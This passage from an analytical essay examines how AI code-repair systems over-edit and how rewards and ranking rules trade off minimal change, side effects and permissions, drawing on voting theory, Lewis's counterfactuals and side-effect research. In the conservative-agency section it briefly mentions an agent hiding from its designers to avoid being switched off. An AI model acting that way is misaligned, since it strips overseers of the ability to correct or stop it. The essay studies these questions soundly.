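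This comparison is between different systems, however, whereas the 400-function experiment changed one clause and held everything else fixed. A system that asks for minimal edits may also use a different model, show it more of the code or make it revise its patch repeatedly. Systems that revised their patches changed 406% more lines than the developers did, while those that didn't changed 96% more. A system's builders may also have added the request because it was already writing too much. Luo and colleagues treat these figures as associations, not as evidence of causation.

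Averages of this kind are also easy to distort. One system's patches changed over 15,000% more lines than the developers' did, and nearly all of its successful patches contained test files or scripts for reproducing the bug, which add lines without changing the program itself. Systems whose prompts only hinted at small changes changed just 50% more lines than the developers, but for the same reasons, this doesn't show that hints work better than requests.

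Luo and colleagues also ran a test closer to the function experiment. They took finished patches from four systems and prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make them more concise, then did the same with RECAP, a smaller model they had trained for the purpose. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 500 and, in brackets, how many more or fewer lines the successful patches changed than the developers' patches did.

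| System | Original patches | Shortened by prompting | Shortened by RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 (+18%) | 215 (+1%) | 258 (−10%) |
| SWE-agent | 333 (+691%) | 303 (+42%) | 357 (+25%) |
| Moatless | 354 (+133%) | 310 (+22%) | 350 (+5%) |
| OpenHands | 359 (+127%) | 330 (+8%) | 363 (−3%) |

A prompt can therefore shrink patches to whole repositories, at least when a model receives it along with a finished patch. But each system solved between 29 and 44 fewer problems after prompting, whereas in the experiment on short functions, the request to preserve code slightly raised the pass rate. A likely reason is that a model can fix a function with one wrong token without changing the rest, while a real problem can need changes in several places, and a model trying to shorten the patch may cut one of them.

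RECAP mostly avoided that loss because, although it broke 93 working patches across the four systems, it repaired 121 that had failed. Luo and colleagues take the repairs as evidence that surplus code had caused failures. That is plausible for SWE-agent, which wrote by far the longest patches of the four and gained the most. But RECAP is itself a capable model that approaches the problem afresh, so some of the 121 repairs may have come more from a second attempt than from shortening the patch.

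Giving too much weight to patch size can reduce the number of problems a model solves. An intermediate version of RECAP, trained only on examples of long patches and their shorter counterparts, solved an average of 276 problems per system, compared with 293 for the same model without any training. It had learned to shorten patches but not when to stop shortening them. Further training, which contrasted developers' patches with the model's own poor attempts, raised the average to 332.

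### What a reward says about priorities

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times and making the attempts that earn higher rewards more likely. Researchers who want small repairs that also work must decide how to reward a large repair that works relative to one that fails.

*When Models Edit Too Much* trained small Qwen3 models with this reward:

- 0.1 − excess, if the repair passes the tests
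- −0.2, if it fails

A passing repair with no excess scores 0.1. As the researchers point out, it scores −0.2 at an excess of 0.3, the same as a failure, and less beyond that. GPT-5.4's passing repairs in the table above had a mean excess of 0.327 after the plain request, so by this measure they would score −0.23 on average, which is worse than code that doesn't work.

This goes further than any of the three defaults, which choose only among solutions that meet the requirement. Here, meeting the requirement is one goal weighed against others, and a model can leave it unmet if doing so makes the edit small enough.

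The exchange rate matters most when the model is unsure. Suppose it can make a minimal repair with no excess that passes with probability p, or a larger one with excess e that is certain to pass. The minimal repair has an expected reward of

0.1p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.3p − 0.2

and the larger one earns 0.1 − e. The minimal repair therefore has the higher expected reward whenever

e > 0.3(1 − p)

If the minimal repair has a 90% chance of passing, the threshold is 0.03, or three needlessly replaced tokens in a function of 100 tokens. Under this reward, replacing those three tokens counts as much as a one-in-ten risk that the repair fails. Someone maintaining hospital software would presumably weigh the two differently, and so would a teacher marking exercises. The figure of 0.3 comes from constants the researchers chose, not from a measurement of how much anyone minds a large edit.

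Ke and colleagues designed a reward that prioritizes correctness over small repairs. An incorrect repair scores 0, and a correct one scores 1 minus a penalty for its size compared with the model's other correct attempts. The penalty cannot exceed a constant β, for which they tried values from 0.05 to 0.25, so a correct repair always scores at least 0.75. In their main version, the penalty applies only when at least 80% of the model's attempts at that bug succeed.

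This is close to a lexicographic order, in which size matters only when repairs are equally correct. It isn't quite one, because training favors repairs that earn the most reward on average. With β at 0.05, a model can gain by choosing a smaller repair that is slightly less likely to be correct, but not if the probability drops by more than five percentage points. Raising β to 0.25 raises that limit to 25 points. In the Python tests, the higher value lowered the share of correct repairs from 91.2% to 88.8%.

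Training without a penalty made the edits larger. The table shows results in Verilog for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The last column counts only correct repairs that changed no more lines than the reference solution.

| Training | Correct repairs | Correct and no larger than the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward with a penalty for size | 68.7% | 68.1% |

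The middle row suggests one source of over-editing in commercial models. If developers reward a model only for passing tests, training does not encourage it to preserve code, and rewriting a function may be an easier way to pass than finding the fault. One Python example had a function that rounded halves in the wrong direction. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the whole function and introduced new errors, while the one trained with the penalty changed the two faulty lines.

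Neither penalty reduced correctness much. *When Models Edit Too Much* used the heavier penalty relative to its reward for correctness, yet a 4-billion-parameter model trained with it passed 78.2% of the time on kinds of bug it had not seen in training, compared with 73.5% for one trained for correctness alone. On real bugs in Java programs, the training cut the same model's average edit from 52 tokens to 35, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. Because the model repairs so few real bugs, its results are weak evidence of how the reward would affect a stronger model.

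### Right by construction

Another result explains why the harsh trade-off between edit size and correctness did so little harm. When the researchers rewarded a model only for small edits, it still passed 77.5% of the time. They attribute this largely to their data, which consisted of working programs broken by small changes. A correct repair was therefore also small, so the model rarely had to choose between a small edit and a correct one.

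The same construction determines what counts as a mistake. One person checked 100 passing repairs with high excess and found that 17 were legitimate alternative fixes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* found that 1.9% of the passing but imprecise repairs it examined had low precision because the model had fixed a genuine bug already in the reference solution. The score treats those edits as surplus, though someone who wanted working code would have welcomed them. SWE-bench Verified uses real problems instead of planted ones, but Luo and colleagues still measure excess against a patch whose author knew what the project needed.

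Such benchmarks can't establish that minimal change is right, as the example of the constant shared by ten callers shows. Suppose a researcher starts with a program in which every download waits 60 seconds and plants a bug by changing the constant to 30. The test requires the report download to wait 60 seconds. The known repair is a single edit that changes the constant back, so a model that adds a separate waiting time for the report is scored as over-editing.

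Suppose instead that the original program let each caller choose a waiting time, with 30 seconds as the fallback, and only the report asked for 60. The researcher removes that option. The faulty program and the test are identical to those in the first case, but the known repair now takes three edits, and a model that changes the constant also alters nine downloads that were working as intended. A benchmark that plants only one-token bugs will contain only the first case.

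## Can the three defaults be combined without letting one rule?

The researchers who rewarded models for small repairs had to decide how much a needless edit should count against a working program. A solver that applies all three defaults must similarly decide how much each should count. It could look for an aggregation rule that gives each default some influence and lets none always prevail, rather than putting one first and using the others only to break ties.

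Voting theorists study the same problem, with voters in place of defaults and candidates in place of solutions. Their best-known result, Arrow's theorem, suggests that no rule can combine the three defaults without letting one of them always decide, but a solver might be able to reject some of its assumptions.

### A majority of defaults

One simple rule is to compare the solutions in pairs and prefer the one that more of the defaults favour. The table shows these comparisons for the four main solutions in the access-rule example.

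| Pair | Fewer edits | Fewer unrequested effects | More pairs permitted | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | B | B |
| A and C | A | A | C | A |
| B and C | Tie | B | C | Tie |
| A and D | Tie | A | D | Tie |
| B and D | D | B | D | D |
| C and D | D | C | C | C |

B beats A and A beats C, so a consistent ranking would have to put B above C. But B and C tie, because they take the same number of edits and the other two defaults rank them in opposite orders. The solver could still pick B if A, B and C are the only options, since neither of the others beats it.

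Adding D removes that option. B beats A, A beats C, C beats D, and D beats B, so whichever of the four the solver picks, two of the three defaults favour replacing it with another. This kind of cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox.

The two compromises between B and C are opening F4 to guests only and opening it to staff only. Neither is part of the cycle, because no permission table beats either one. They also tie with each other, so a solver looking for an unbeaten table couldn't choose between them. Opening F4 to guests only would let guests read a file that staff can't, although the request was to restrict guests.

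### Arrow's theorem for defaults

Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, asked whether any rule could do better. They studied default reasoning, in which a system draws plausible conclusions from incomplete information. Suppose a system knows that Quakers are typically pacifists, that Republicans typically are not, and that Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. One criterion supports concluding that he was a pacifist, and another supports the opposite. Researchers had proposed many criteria for such cases and hoped to combine them in one universal theory.

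Doyle and Wellman treated each criterion as a ranking and adapted a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow had published in 1951. They set out five conditions for a reasonable aggregation rule. Applied to the three defaults, the conditions are:

1. The rule accepts any rankings and always produces a consistent one. If x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.
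2. If at least one default favours x over y and none favours y over x, then x ranks above y.
3. The order of x and y depends only on how the defaults rank those two solutions.
4. No default is a dictator, which would mean that whenever it favoured one solution over another, the combined ranking did too, whatever the other defaults favoured.
5. If any default can compare x and y, the combined ranking compares them too, even if it only ranks them as equal.

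No rule can meet all five conditions when there are three or more solutions. With only two solutions, a majority vote meets them all.

Majority voting breaks the first condition because it can produce a cycle. A points system avoids cycles but breaks the third condition. Suppose that, for each default, the solver gives two points to the best of A, B and C, one to the next and none to the last, sharing the points equally when solutions tie. B gets 3.5 points, A gets 3 and C gets 2.5. If the solver then adds D and gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, all four solutions get 4.5, so B no longer ranks above A even though neither has changed.

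Doyle and Wellman note that practical reasoning systems often have this flaw, because their preferences depend on which alternatives they happen to represent explicitly. A repair tool that awarded points this way could change its choice between two good repairs because it had also generated a bad one.

### Why a fixed order remains

Doyle and Wellman also derive a corollary for rules that leave some conflicts unresolved. If such a rule meets the first three conditions, one default is a dictator in any group of three or more solutions where the rule resolves every conflict. The rule can therefore avoid a dictator only by leaving some pairs of solutions unranked.

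Even if one default is a dictator, the others can break its ties, as in a lexicographic order. Doyle and Wellman conclude that every rule that resolves conflicts and meets their first three conditions is equivalent to such an order. They compare it to a hierarchy of courts, where the highest court to hear a case decides it. The theorem doesn't show which default should come first, so all six orders of the three defaults remain available.

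Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002), in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, similarly show, in a more general setting, that the lexicographic rule is the only way to combine preferences that meets a set of natural conditions similar to Arrow's. Their version also allows criteria to share a level of priority. Two operators can express any arrangement of priorities. "But" puts one criterion ahead of another, and "on the other hand" puts them on the same level.

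For example, a solver could put minimal change first and the other two defaults together on the level below. A and D tie on edits. Least side effect then favours A and weakness favours D, so the combined ranking puts neither above the other. Sharing a level avoids ranking one of the two defaults over the other, but a solver that has to act still needs a way to pick a solution.

Doyle and Wellman find lexicographic orders too rigid, because lower-ranked criteria can't override a higher one, even if they all agree and a great deal is at stake. In the earlier example of the shared constant, a solver that puts minimal change first would accept 99 unrequested effects to save two edits, while one that puts least side effect first would make a thousand extra edits to avoid a single unrequested effect. No lexicographic order fits the view that edits and effects both matter but neither matters absolutely.

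A lexicographic order also makes it harder to add a new criterion. Suppose an office wants its solver to favour changes that are easy to undo. Somebody would have to rank this fourth default against the other three for all future tasks. If it ranked first, it would override the others in every conflict, including ones nobody had anticipated.

Letting each default decide different choices doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose minimal change decides between options w and x and ranks w higher, while least side effect decides between y and z and ranks y higher. If all three defaults rank x above y, and z above w, the combined ranking is circular, with w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w. Doyle and Wellman take this argument from the economist Amartya Sen, who used it to show that individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences.

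### Do fixed rankings escape the theorem?

The strongest objection to using the theorem here is that it concerns rules that must handle any set of rankings. That requirement makes sense for an election, because voters can rank the candidates however they like. But the office's starting rule and a way of counting edits fix every solution's place in the three defaults' rankings, so it is hard to see why a rule for combining them should have to handle rankings in which A is the weakest solution.

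Philosophers of science have had a similar debate. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by several criteria, such as accuracy and simplicity, and that there is no single correct way to weigh them. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, pointed out that Arrow's conditions seem just as reasonable for these criteria as for voters. If they do apply, Arrow's theorem implies that there is no acceptable method for choosing a theory, whereas Kuhn believed there were many.

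In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) replied that the theorem requires the criteria's rankings to vary more than they can. New data can change which of two theories fits better, but not which is simpler. He illustrated this with a model in which fit and simplicity rank seven theories. If both criteria could rank the theories in any way, there would be more than two billion combinations of rankings. In the model, there are at most 511, because the simplicity ranking is fixed and there are only 511 possible sets of data.

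Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted that a rule for choosing theories doesn't have to handle impossible rankings, but pointed out that Arrow's other conditions can still be incompatible when the rankings are restricted. Morreau had therefore not shown that scientists could avoid the problem. The most important case, with one fixed criterion and one that could vary freely, remained unsolved. Okasha reported that the economist John Weymark had partly solved it, for criteria that never rank two theories as equal. A rule can then meet Arrow's other conditions, but any three theories will include a pair on which one criterion always prevails.

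In a single access-rule task, all three rankings are fixed, so the theorem doesn't restrict how the solver combines them. The solver could rank the four solutions B, A, D, C, which is consistent and overrules every default at least once. B is above A despite taking more edits, D is above C despite having more unrequested effects, and A is above D despite permitting fewer pairs.

There are 24 ways to rank the four solutions without ties, and in 18 of them no default is a dictator. The solver therefore avoids Arrow's problem but now faces Kuhn's, because nothing in the task favours one of these 18 rankings over the others.

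### One rule for many tasks

A solver usually needs a rule that it can also apply to tasks it hasn't seen yet. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) likewise argues that using one rule for all sets of theories is simpler for scientists than switching rules whenever the theories or criteria change. Even if each criterion ranks a given set of theories in only one way, the rankings differ between sets.

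Morreau also proved a version of Arrow's theorem that applies to a rule used in many cases. It requires only that every combination of rankings occurs for some three alternatives, not that the same three alternatives could be ranked in every possible way. Morreau calls a set of cases with this variety "rich". In his model, 12 theories and 52 sets of data were enough for this variety.

The other main requirement is neutrality. If the criteria rank one pair of alternatives exactly as they rank another pair, a neutral rule treats both pairs alike. Morreau shows that if a neutral rule covers a rich set of cases, always produces a consistent ranking and respects unanimous preferences, one criterion must be a dictator.

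The proof shows how one default comes to decide the outcome even if the method of combining them was meant to balance all three. The defaults can be listed in any order, and (x, y, y) means that the first favours x while the other two favour y.

1. Under (y, y, y), y must win, and under (x, x, x), x must win. If the defaults switch from y to x one at a time, y must stop winning at some point. Suppose this happens when the second default switches, so that y wins under (x, y, y) but not under (x, x, y).
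2. Take any two solutions, a and c, where the second default favours c. The other two defaults can rank a and c in any way.
3. Because the tasks are varied, the same rankings of a and c also occur in a task with a third solution, b. The first default ranks b above both a and c, the second ranks it between them, and the third ranks it below both.
4. The pattern for b and c is (b, c, c), so c ranks above b.
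5. The pattern for b and a is (b, b, a), so a doesn't rank above b.
6. For the ranking to be consistent, c must therefore rank above a, as the second default favours.

The other two defaults' rankings of a and c made no difference, so the second default is a dictator. The same argument works if y stops winning when a different default switches.

The three defaults seem to meet the requirement for variety if the solver has to handle many kinds of task. Solutions can add permissions as well as remove them, so with enough users and files, a solution with fewer unrequested effects can grant either more or fewer permissions. The number of edits depends on how someone happened to write the rules, so it can rank the same solutions in many different orders.

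In some formats, minimal change and least side effect always agree. This happens, for example, if an office keeps one table entry for each user-file pair and every solution makes all the requested changes. Under majority voting, weakness then decides only when the other two defaults rank solutions equally. The voting is consistent, but it gives the same results as a lexicographic order with weakness last.

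Neutrality is easier to question. Morreau sees no reason why fit and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics. Similarly, people might want to treat unrequested permissions differently in an office than in a restaurant. But to set different priorities, a solver would need some knowledge of files and food, and the rankings don't provide it.

### Setting an exchange rate

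Another way to escape Arrow's theorem is to use more information than the rankings contain. The solver knows how many unrequested effects B and C have, not just that B has fewer. *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* questions whether scientists can escape Arrow's result by drawing finer distinctions between theories, but edits, effects and permissions are at least easy to count.

But more precise measurements aren't enough. Drawing on work by Sen, Okasha explains that a rule also needs some way to compare amounts across criteria, such as a gain in accuracy with a loss of simplicity. Doyle and Wellman make the same point and note that a rule with both kinds of information can use a weighted sum. For the three defaults, the solver could choose the solution with the lowest cost:

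cost = w₁ × edits + w₂ × unrequested effects − w₃ × permitted pairs

The three weights are positive numbers that set the importance of each default. Moving from A to B takes one more edit, but it removes three unrequested effects and permits three more pairs. B therefore has the lower cost if w₁ is less than 3(w₂ + w₃). Moving from B to C permits five more pairs but adds five unrequested effects, so C has the lower cost if w₃ is greater than w₂. The same two comparisons also determine when D wins:

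| | w₂ greater than w₃ | w₃ greater than w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ less than 3(w₂ + w₃) | B | C |
| w₁ greater than 3(w₂ + w₃) | A | D |

For any given weights, this rule ranks every solution consistently, and it can do so without making any one default a dictator. But which solution wins depends on the weights, and the task "guests must not read F1" doesn't specify them.

Giving the three defaults equal weights does not produce a single answer, because B and C tie with the two compromises between them when every weight is 1. The result also depends on the units. If the solver counts changed characters instead of edits, and each edit in the example changes ten characters, the effect is the same as multiplying w₁ by ten. A and D then tie for the lowest score.

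Okasha describes a limited kind of comparison that doesn't depend on units. Scientists may be able to say that one theory has 10% less scope than another but is 15% more accurate, even if they measure scope and accuracy on unrelated scales. A solver could apply this by multiplying the number of edits by the number of unrequested effects and dividing by the number of permitted pairs. Counting characters instead of edits would then multiply every score by ten and leave the order unchanged.

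However, B has no unrequested effects, so its score would be zero even if it took a thousand edits. Least side effect would decide the outcome whenever a solution had no unrequested effects. The solver would also have to justify treating a 10% change in each count as equally important.

Boyer-Kassem suggests using grades, such as "good", "fair" and "poor", instead of rankings or exact amounts. If the grades mean the same thing for every criterion, infinitely many rules meet a set of conditions similar to Arrow's. He favours a rule called Majority Judgment, which compares alternatives by their median grade and uses the remaining grades to break ties. One mistaken grade usually matters less under this rule than it would in an average.

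The solver would still have to decide where one grade ends and the next begins, and those boundaries can change the ranking, much as the weights can. Suppose it grades two edits as fair, no unrequested effects as good and 18 permitted pairs as good. If it grades five unrequested effects as poor and 13 permitted pairs as fair, B ranks above C. If it instead grades the five effects as fair and the 13 pairs as poor, C ranks above B.

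People can sometimes justify an exchange rate between two criteria. The Akaike criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models, scores each model by its log-likelihood, a measure of how well it fits the data, minus its number of parameters. An extra parameter is worthwhile only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one. Statisticians can argue about whether this rate is right because they want a model that predicts well, and a model with too many parameters may fit errors in the existing data and predict new data less accurately.

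An office could set weights for the three defaults in a similar way if it knew how much effort an extra rule takes to maintain, how much work staff lose when they can't open a file, and how much harm a leak would cause. The request to keep guests out of F1 contains none of that information.

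## Which arguments for an order do not appeal to the author?

The words "guests must not read F1" don't settle how a solver should rank or weight the three defaults, but five arguments from outside the request might supply a reason for some order. They appeal to how philosophers rank small and large departures from reality, the value of keeping options open, the interests of people outside the task, the ease of checking a small edit, and the wish to avoid the worst mistake.

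A solver with no model of the author can't use an argument that depends on what this author wanted. It could use one that depends on what authors usually want, but someone has to supply that knowledge, and it will mislead the solver whenever the author is unusual. An argument based on other people's interests, or one that needs no facts about people, would hold whatever the author wanted.

### Nixon and the button

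The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, faced a conflict much like the one between minimal change and least side effect. He was explaining counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some possible world where A and C both happen is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where A happens without C.

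Kit Fine objected to Lewis's account with a case about President Nixon. Suppose Nixon had a working button that would have launched a nuclear attack. It then seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world in which he presses the button and the signal fails looks far more like ours than one in which the holocaust happens, so Lewis's account seems to make the claim false.

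Lewis replied by comparing four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button. He assumed that the laws of nature are deterministic, and he called any breach of the actual world's laws a miracle.

| World | Miracles | Match with the actual world |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | One small one, shortly before Nixon presses the button | Exact until the miracle; a holocaust afterwards |
| w₂ | None | Never exact, even in the remote past |
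| w₃ | Two small ones, the second of which stops the signal | Exact until the first miracle; close but never exact afterwards |
| w₄ | A small one, then a vast one that stops the signal and erases every trace | Exact except for a short interval |

Fine's claim comes out true only if w₁ is the closest of the four. Lewis worked out which priorities would make it so:

1. Avoid big, widespread miracles.
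2. Make the region of exact match as large as possible.
3. Avoid small miracles.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in things people care about greatly.

The first priority eliminates w₄ and the second eliminates w₂. The third then favours w₁ over w₃, because w₃ contains an extra miracle. If a small miracle is like an edit, this last step puts minimal change ahead of least side effect, since one edit with catastrophic effects beats two edits with hardly any. (The order is not simply "fewest miracles first", or w₂ would win.)

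Lewis openly based his order on judgments about counterfactuals. He held that we must use what we know about them to discover the right kind of similarity, "not the other way around". He granted that the high rank of exact match isn't intuitively obvious, and he expected other contexts to need other orders. For example, he thought it could be right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had commanded the troops in Korea, or that he would have used catapults, depending on the conversation.

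The order has some support beyond its fit with our judgements. Lewis cited Jonathan Bennett's observation that if worlds like w₂ were the closest, counterfactuals would be useless, because we know far too little to work out which are true. The list also implies that the future depends on the present while the past does not, although Lewis did not write this asymmetry into it. One small miracle is enough to make two worlds diverge, but bringing them back together takes a great many, because even one press of a button leaves fingerprints, memories and light waves behind. Elga's *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* argues that the analysis fails to produce the asymmetry in many ordinary cases.

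Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, doubt that such an order could hold generally. They apply Arrow's theorem to kinds of similarity and note that if Lewis meant his priorities to be strict, the avoidance of big miracles is a dictator in Arrow's sense. They find it implausible that similarity in general works this way. If a man's nose is more like Caesar's than Pompey's nose was, it doesn't follow that the man is more like Caesar overall than Pompey was. They add that Lewis may have intended trade-offs, and that his list in any case covers only deterministic worlds and ordinary contexts.

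Lewis's order has a more basic problem for a solver. Suppose Fine's case is turned into a task, "the button must be down". The solver can press the button, which takes one action and starts a war, or cut the wire first, which takes two actions and changes almost nothing else. Lewis's third priority favours leaving the wire alone. Yet people who agree that pressing the button would have caused a holocaust will still want the solver to cut the wire. Lewis's order helps to work out what would follow from an act, so it has to let the consequences follow, whereas a solver is choosing which consequences to bring about.

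A solver's designer could copy Lewis's method instead of his list and look for the order that best fits our judgements about tasks. That might work well, but the order would still rest on what authors usually want, because those judgements would be about what people mean when they ask for things.

### Keeping options open

One argument from economics supports caution without relying on anybody's instructions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that preserving land has an extra value if development is permanent and the government may later learn more about what the land is worth. The extra value arises because a government that preserves the land can still choose to develop it. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it exists even if the decision-maker does not dislike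 risk.

The same reasoning applies to F4, which solution C opens and solution B leaves closed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that F4 is harmless, in which case opening it is worth 10 units a month to the office. There is a 10% chance that it is confidential, in which case opening it causes a single loss of 100, because nobody can make a guest forget what they have read. Over two months, the expected values are:

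- Open F4 now: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8
- Never open it: 0
- Keep it closed for a month, find out what it contains, and open it if it is harmless: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Opening F4 now is better than never opening it if nobody will ever find out what it contains, but if somebody will find out within a month, waiting is better than opening it now, even though it gives up a month of use.

This is a good reason to prefer B to C, but it doesn't put any of the three defaults first. It doesn't concern the number of edits, and it distinguishes unrequested effects that somebody can undo from those that nobody can. Solution A has three unrequested effects, and an administrator can reverse them all in a minute by letting the staff read F1 again. On this argument, they should count for much less than C's five.

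The argument also depends on learning, since delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the ignorance, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. A solver that never hears from the author won't learn anything, so the option is valuable only if somebody else notices the mistake and corrects it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for delay holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails for decision-makers who are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. An office that needs F4 for a meeting this afternoon may be in that position.

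It is also unclear what counts as irreversible. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. The administrator can give the staff F1 back tomorrow, but that won't help if they needed it for an audit today. A solver therefore needs some standard for which losses matter before it can sort effects into permanent and temporary.

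### Where a distribution over goals comes in

AI researchers have tried to build the value of open options into an agent's reward. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes task specification as a repeated exchange in which designers supply a reward, watch what the agent does and correct it. Correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked the machinery. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation, compares each action with doing nothing and reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much the action changes its ability to earn a set of auxiliary rewards. Gains in ability are penalized as well as losses, because an agent that hides from its designers to avoid being switched off becomes more able to pursue most goals.

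Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They add a reward for being able to carry out a future task. When actions have predictable results, the extra reward in state s is

r(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^Nᵢ(s)

Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach goal i from s, and γ is between 0 and 1, so a distant goal adds less than a near one and an unreachable goal adds nothing. D(s) is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. The constant β sets the importance of future tasks, and the researchers choose the highest value that still lets the agent finish the current task.

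The distribution F gives the probability that goal i will be the next task. Krakovna and colleagues make it uniform, so every possible state of the world is equally likely to be the next goal. Other choices of F produce very different agents. If all the probability goes to the starting state, the agent earns the extra reward only for being able to put everything back. Once a task requires a permanent change, such as breaking an egg for an omelette, the agent can't restore the starting state, and the extra reward no longer gives it a reason to avoid further damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

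A uniform distribution depends on how the designer describes the world, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Suppose a robot can take either of two shortcuts. One breaks a vase and the other wipes ten lines of notes off a whiteboard, and the robot can repair neither. If the description has one fact for the vase and one for each line of notes, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible states. With γ close to 1, the extra reward is roughly proportional to the share of states the robot can still reach.

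| Description of the whiteboard | States in all | Reachable after breaking the vase | Reachable after wiping the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten facts, one per line | 2,048 | 1,024 | 2 |
| One fact, "the notes are there" | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The robot breaks the vase under the longer description and has no preference under the shorter one, even though the vase and the notes are the same and F is uniform in both cases. To choose between the descriptions, or to replace F with something better, the designer has to consider which future tasks people are likely to set. So this version of the argument depends on what authors usually want, even though it needs no information about the author of the present task.

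The best reply, from Turner and colleagues, is that the exact goals may hardly matter. They tested agents with randomly generated auxiliary rewards in small grid worlds, including one where an agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner. As few as five random rewards produced cautious behaviour. The researchers infer that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others, because a broken machine or a blocked path hinders many goals at once.

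That is plausible for damage that is bad for nearly everything, and it shows that an agent can avoid some side effects without knowing what its designers value. It helps less when the agent must choose between two losses, as with the vase and the notes. It also leaves open how heavily the penalty should count against the task. Turner and colleagues call this weight λ and loosely interpret it as the designer's beliefs about how wrong the stated reward might be. Their agent never finished its task when λ was above 1, and it caused side effects again when λ was small. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the lack of a principled way to choose λ among the method's main limitations. It proposes adjusting λ during use to limit the rate of undesirable outcomes, which requires someone to identify those outcomes.

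Choosing a baseline also means making assumptions about what people want. Turner and colleagues explain that comparing with the starting state assumes the world was already arranged in a helpful way, while comparing with what would have happened without the agent assumes that processes already under way will arrange it that way. Krakovna and colleagues found that their basic reward, which has no baseline, could lead an agent to take food from a person who was eating it, because eaten food is unavailable for future tasks. They corrected this by removing the reward for keeping goals reachable when those goals would have become unreachable anyway.

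Neither of two common ways to apply a do-nothing baseline works in every case. If the agent always compares its results with a world in which it never acted, it may rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then dispose of the vase to match that world. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step. But Krakovna and colleagues show that this agent may leave the front door open on its way to the shops. Once the door is open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent intervenes, so the breakage is now part of the baseline and the agent receives no penalty for it.

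### People who never agreed to the task

A self-driving car designed only to minimize journey time will drive through puddles at full speed and soak pedestrians. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar use this example in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* to show how an agent can perform its task perfectly, given its model of the world, and still do harm. Although the passenger may decide how much of their own time to give up, they have no comparable right to decide how much pedestrians get splashed.

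Other people's interests are a reason to put least side effect first, and that reason would hold even if the passenger enjoyed soaking pedestrians. Long edits mostly burden the author and whoever maintains the work. In the shared constant example, the other nine callers may belong to teams that don't know about the slow report, which is a reason to make two more edits and leave their time limits unchanged. In the office example, A takes F1 away from three members of staff who had no part in the request, and C may expose whoever F4 is about. B affects only the guests, whom the task names.

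The number of unrequested effects is a poor measure of anybody's interests. If somebody lives in the flat below the running tap, a solver that floods the floor to match a do-nothing baseline will also send water through that neighbour's ceiling. Similarly, silencing a smoke alarm with the fewest side effects means not waking the neighbours, even if there is a fire. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri make the related complaint that several methods, including those of Turner and Krakovna and their colleagues, do not distinguish good high-impact actions from bad ones. They note that an agent may sometimes need to have a large impact to protect people.

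A defender can drop the count and say the solver should first avoid harming people outside the task. I think most readers would accept that, at least for serious harms, but it isn't one of the three defaults. It also requires the solver to know which changes harm people and by how much. Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for keeping human models out of AI systems apply to models of bystanders too. Without such a model, the solver could presume that people want things left as they are. That is often true of staff who use a file, but neighbours who live below a running tap would want it turned off.

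If every road to the destination has puddles, the car can't avoid splashing people altogether, so it must weigh the harm against the journey. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a lexicographic order that puts the task first and side effects second, with some slack on the task. For example, if the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the slack is two minutes, the car takes the route of up to 22 minutes that splashes the fewest people. They warn that this order is unsuitable for side effects that threaten safety, because the task still has priority.

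They also say that the right balance depends on the user's tolerance for side effects, so the agent needs the user's feedback. That makes sense when the user bears the side effects, as when a robot vacuum cleaner scratches its owner's floor. But on the road, the pedestrian gets wet so that the passenger can save the two minutes, and an argument from the pedestrian's interests can't let the passenger set the size of the slack.

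### Which edit is easier to check?

A practical argument for minimal change is that small edits are easier to check than large ones. If the solver might be wrong about what the author wanted, it should produce something the author can check.

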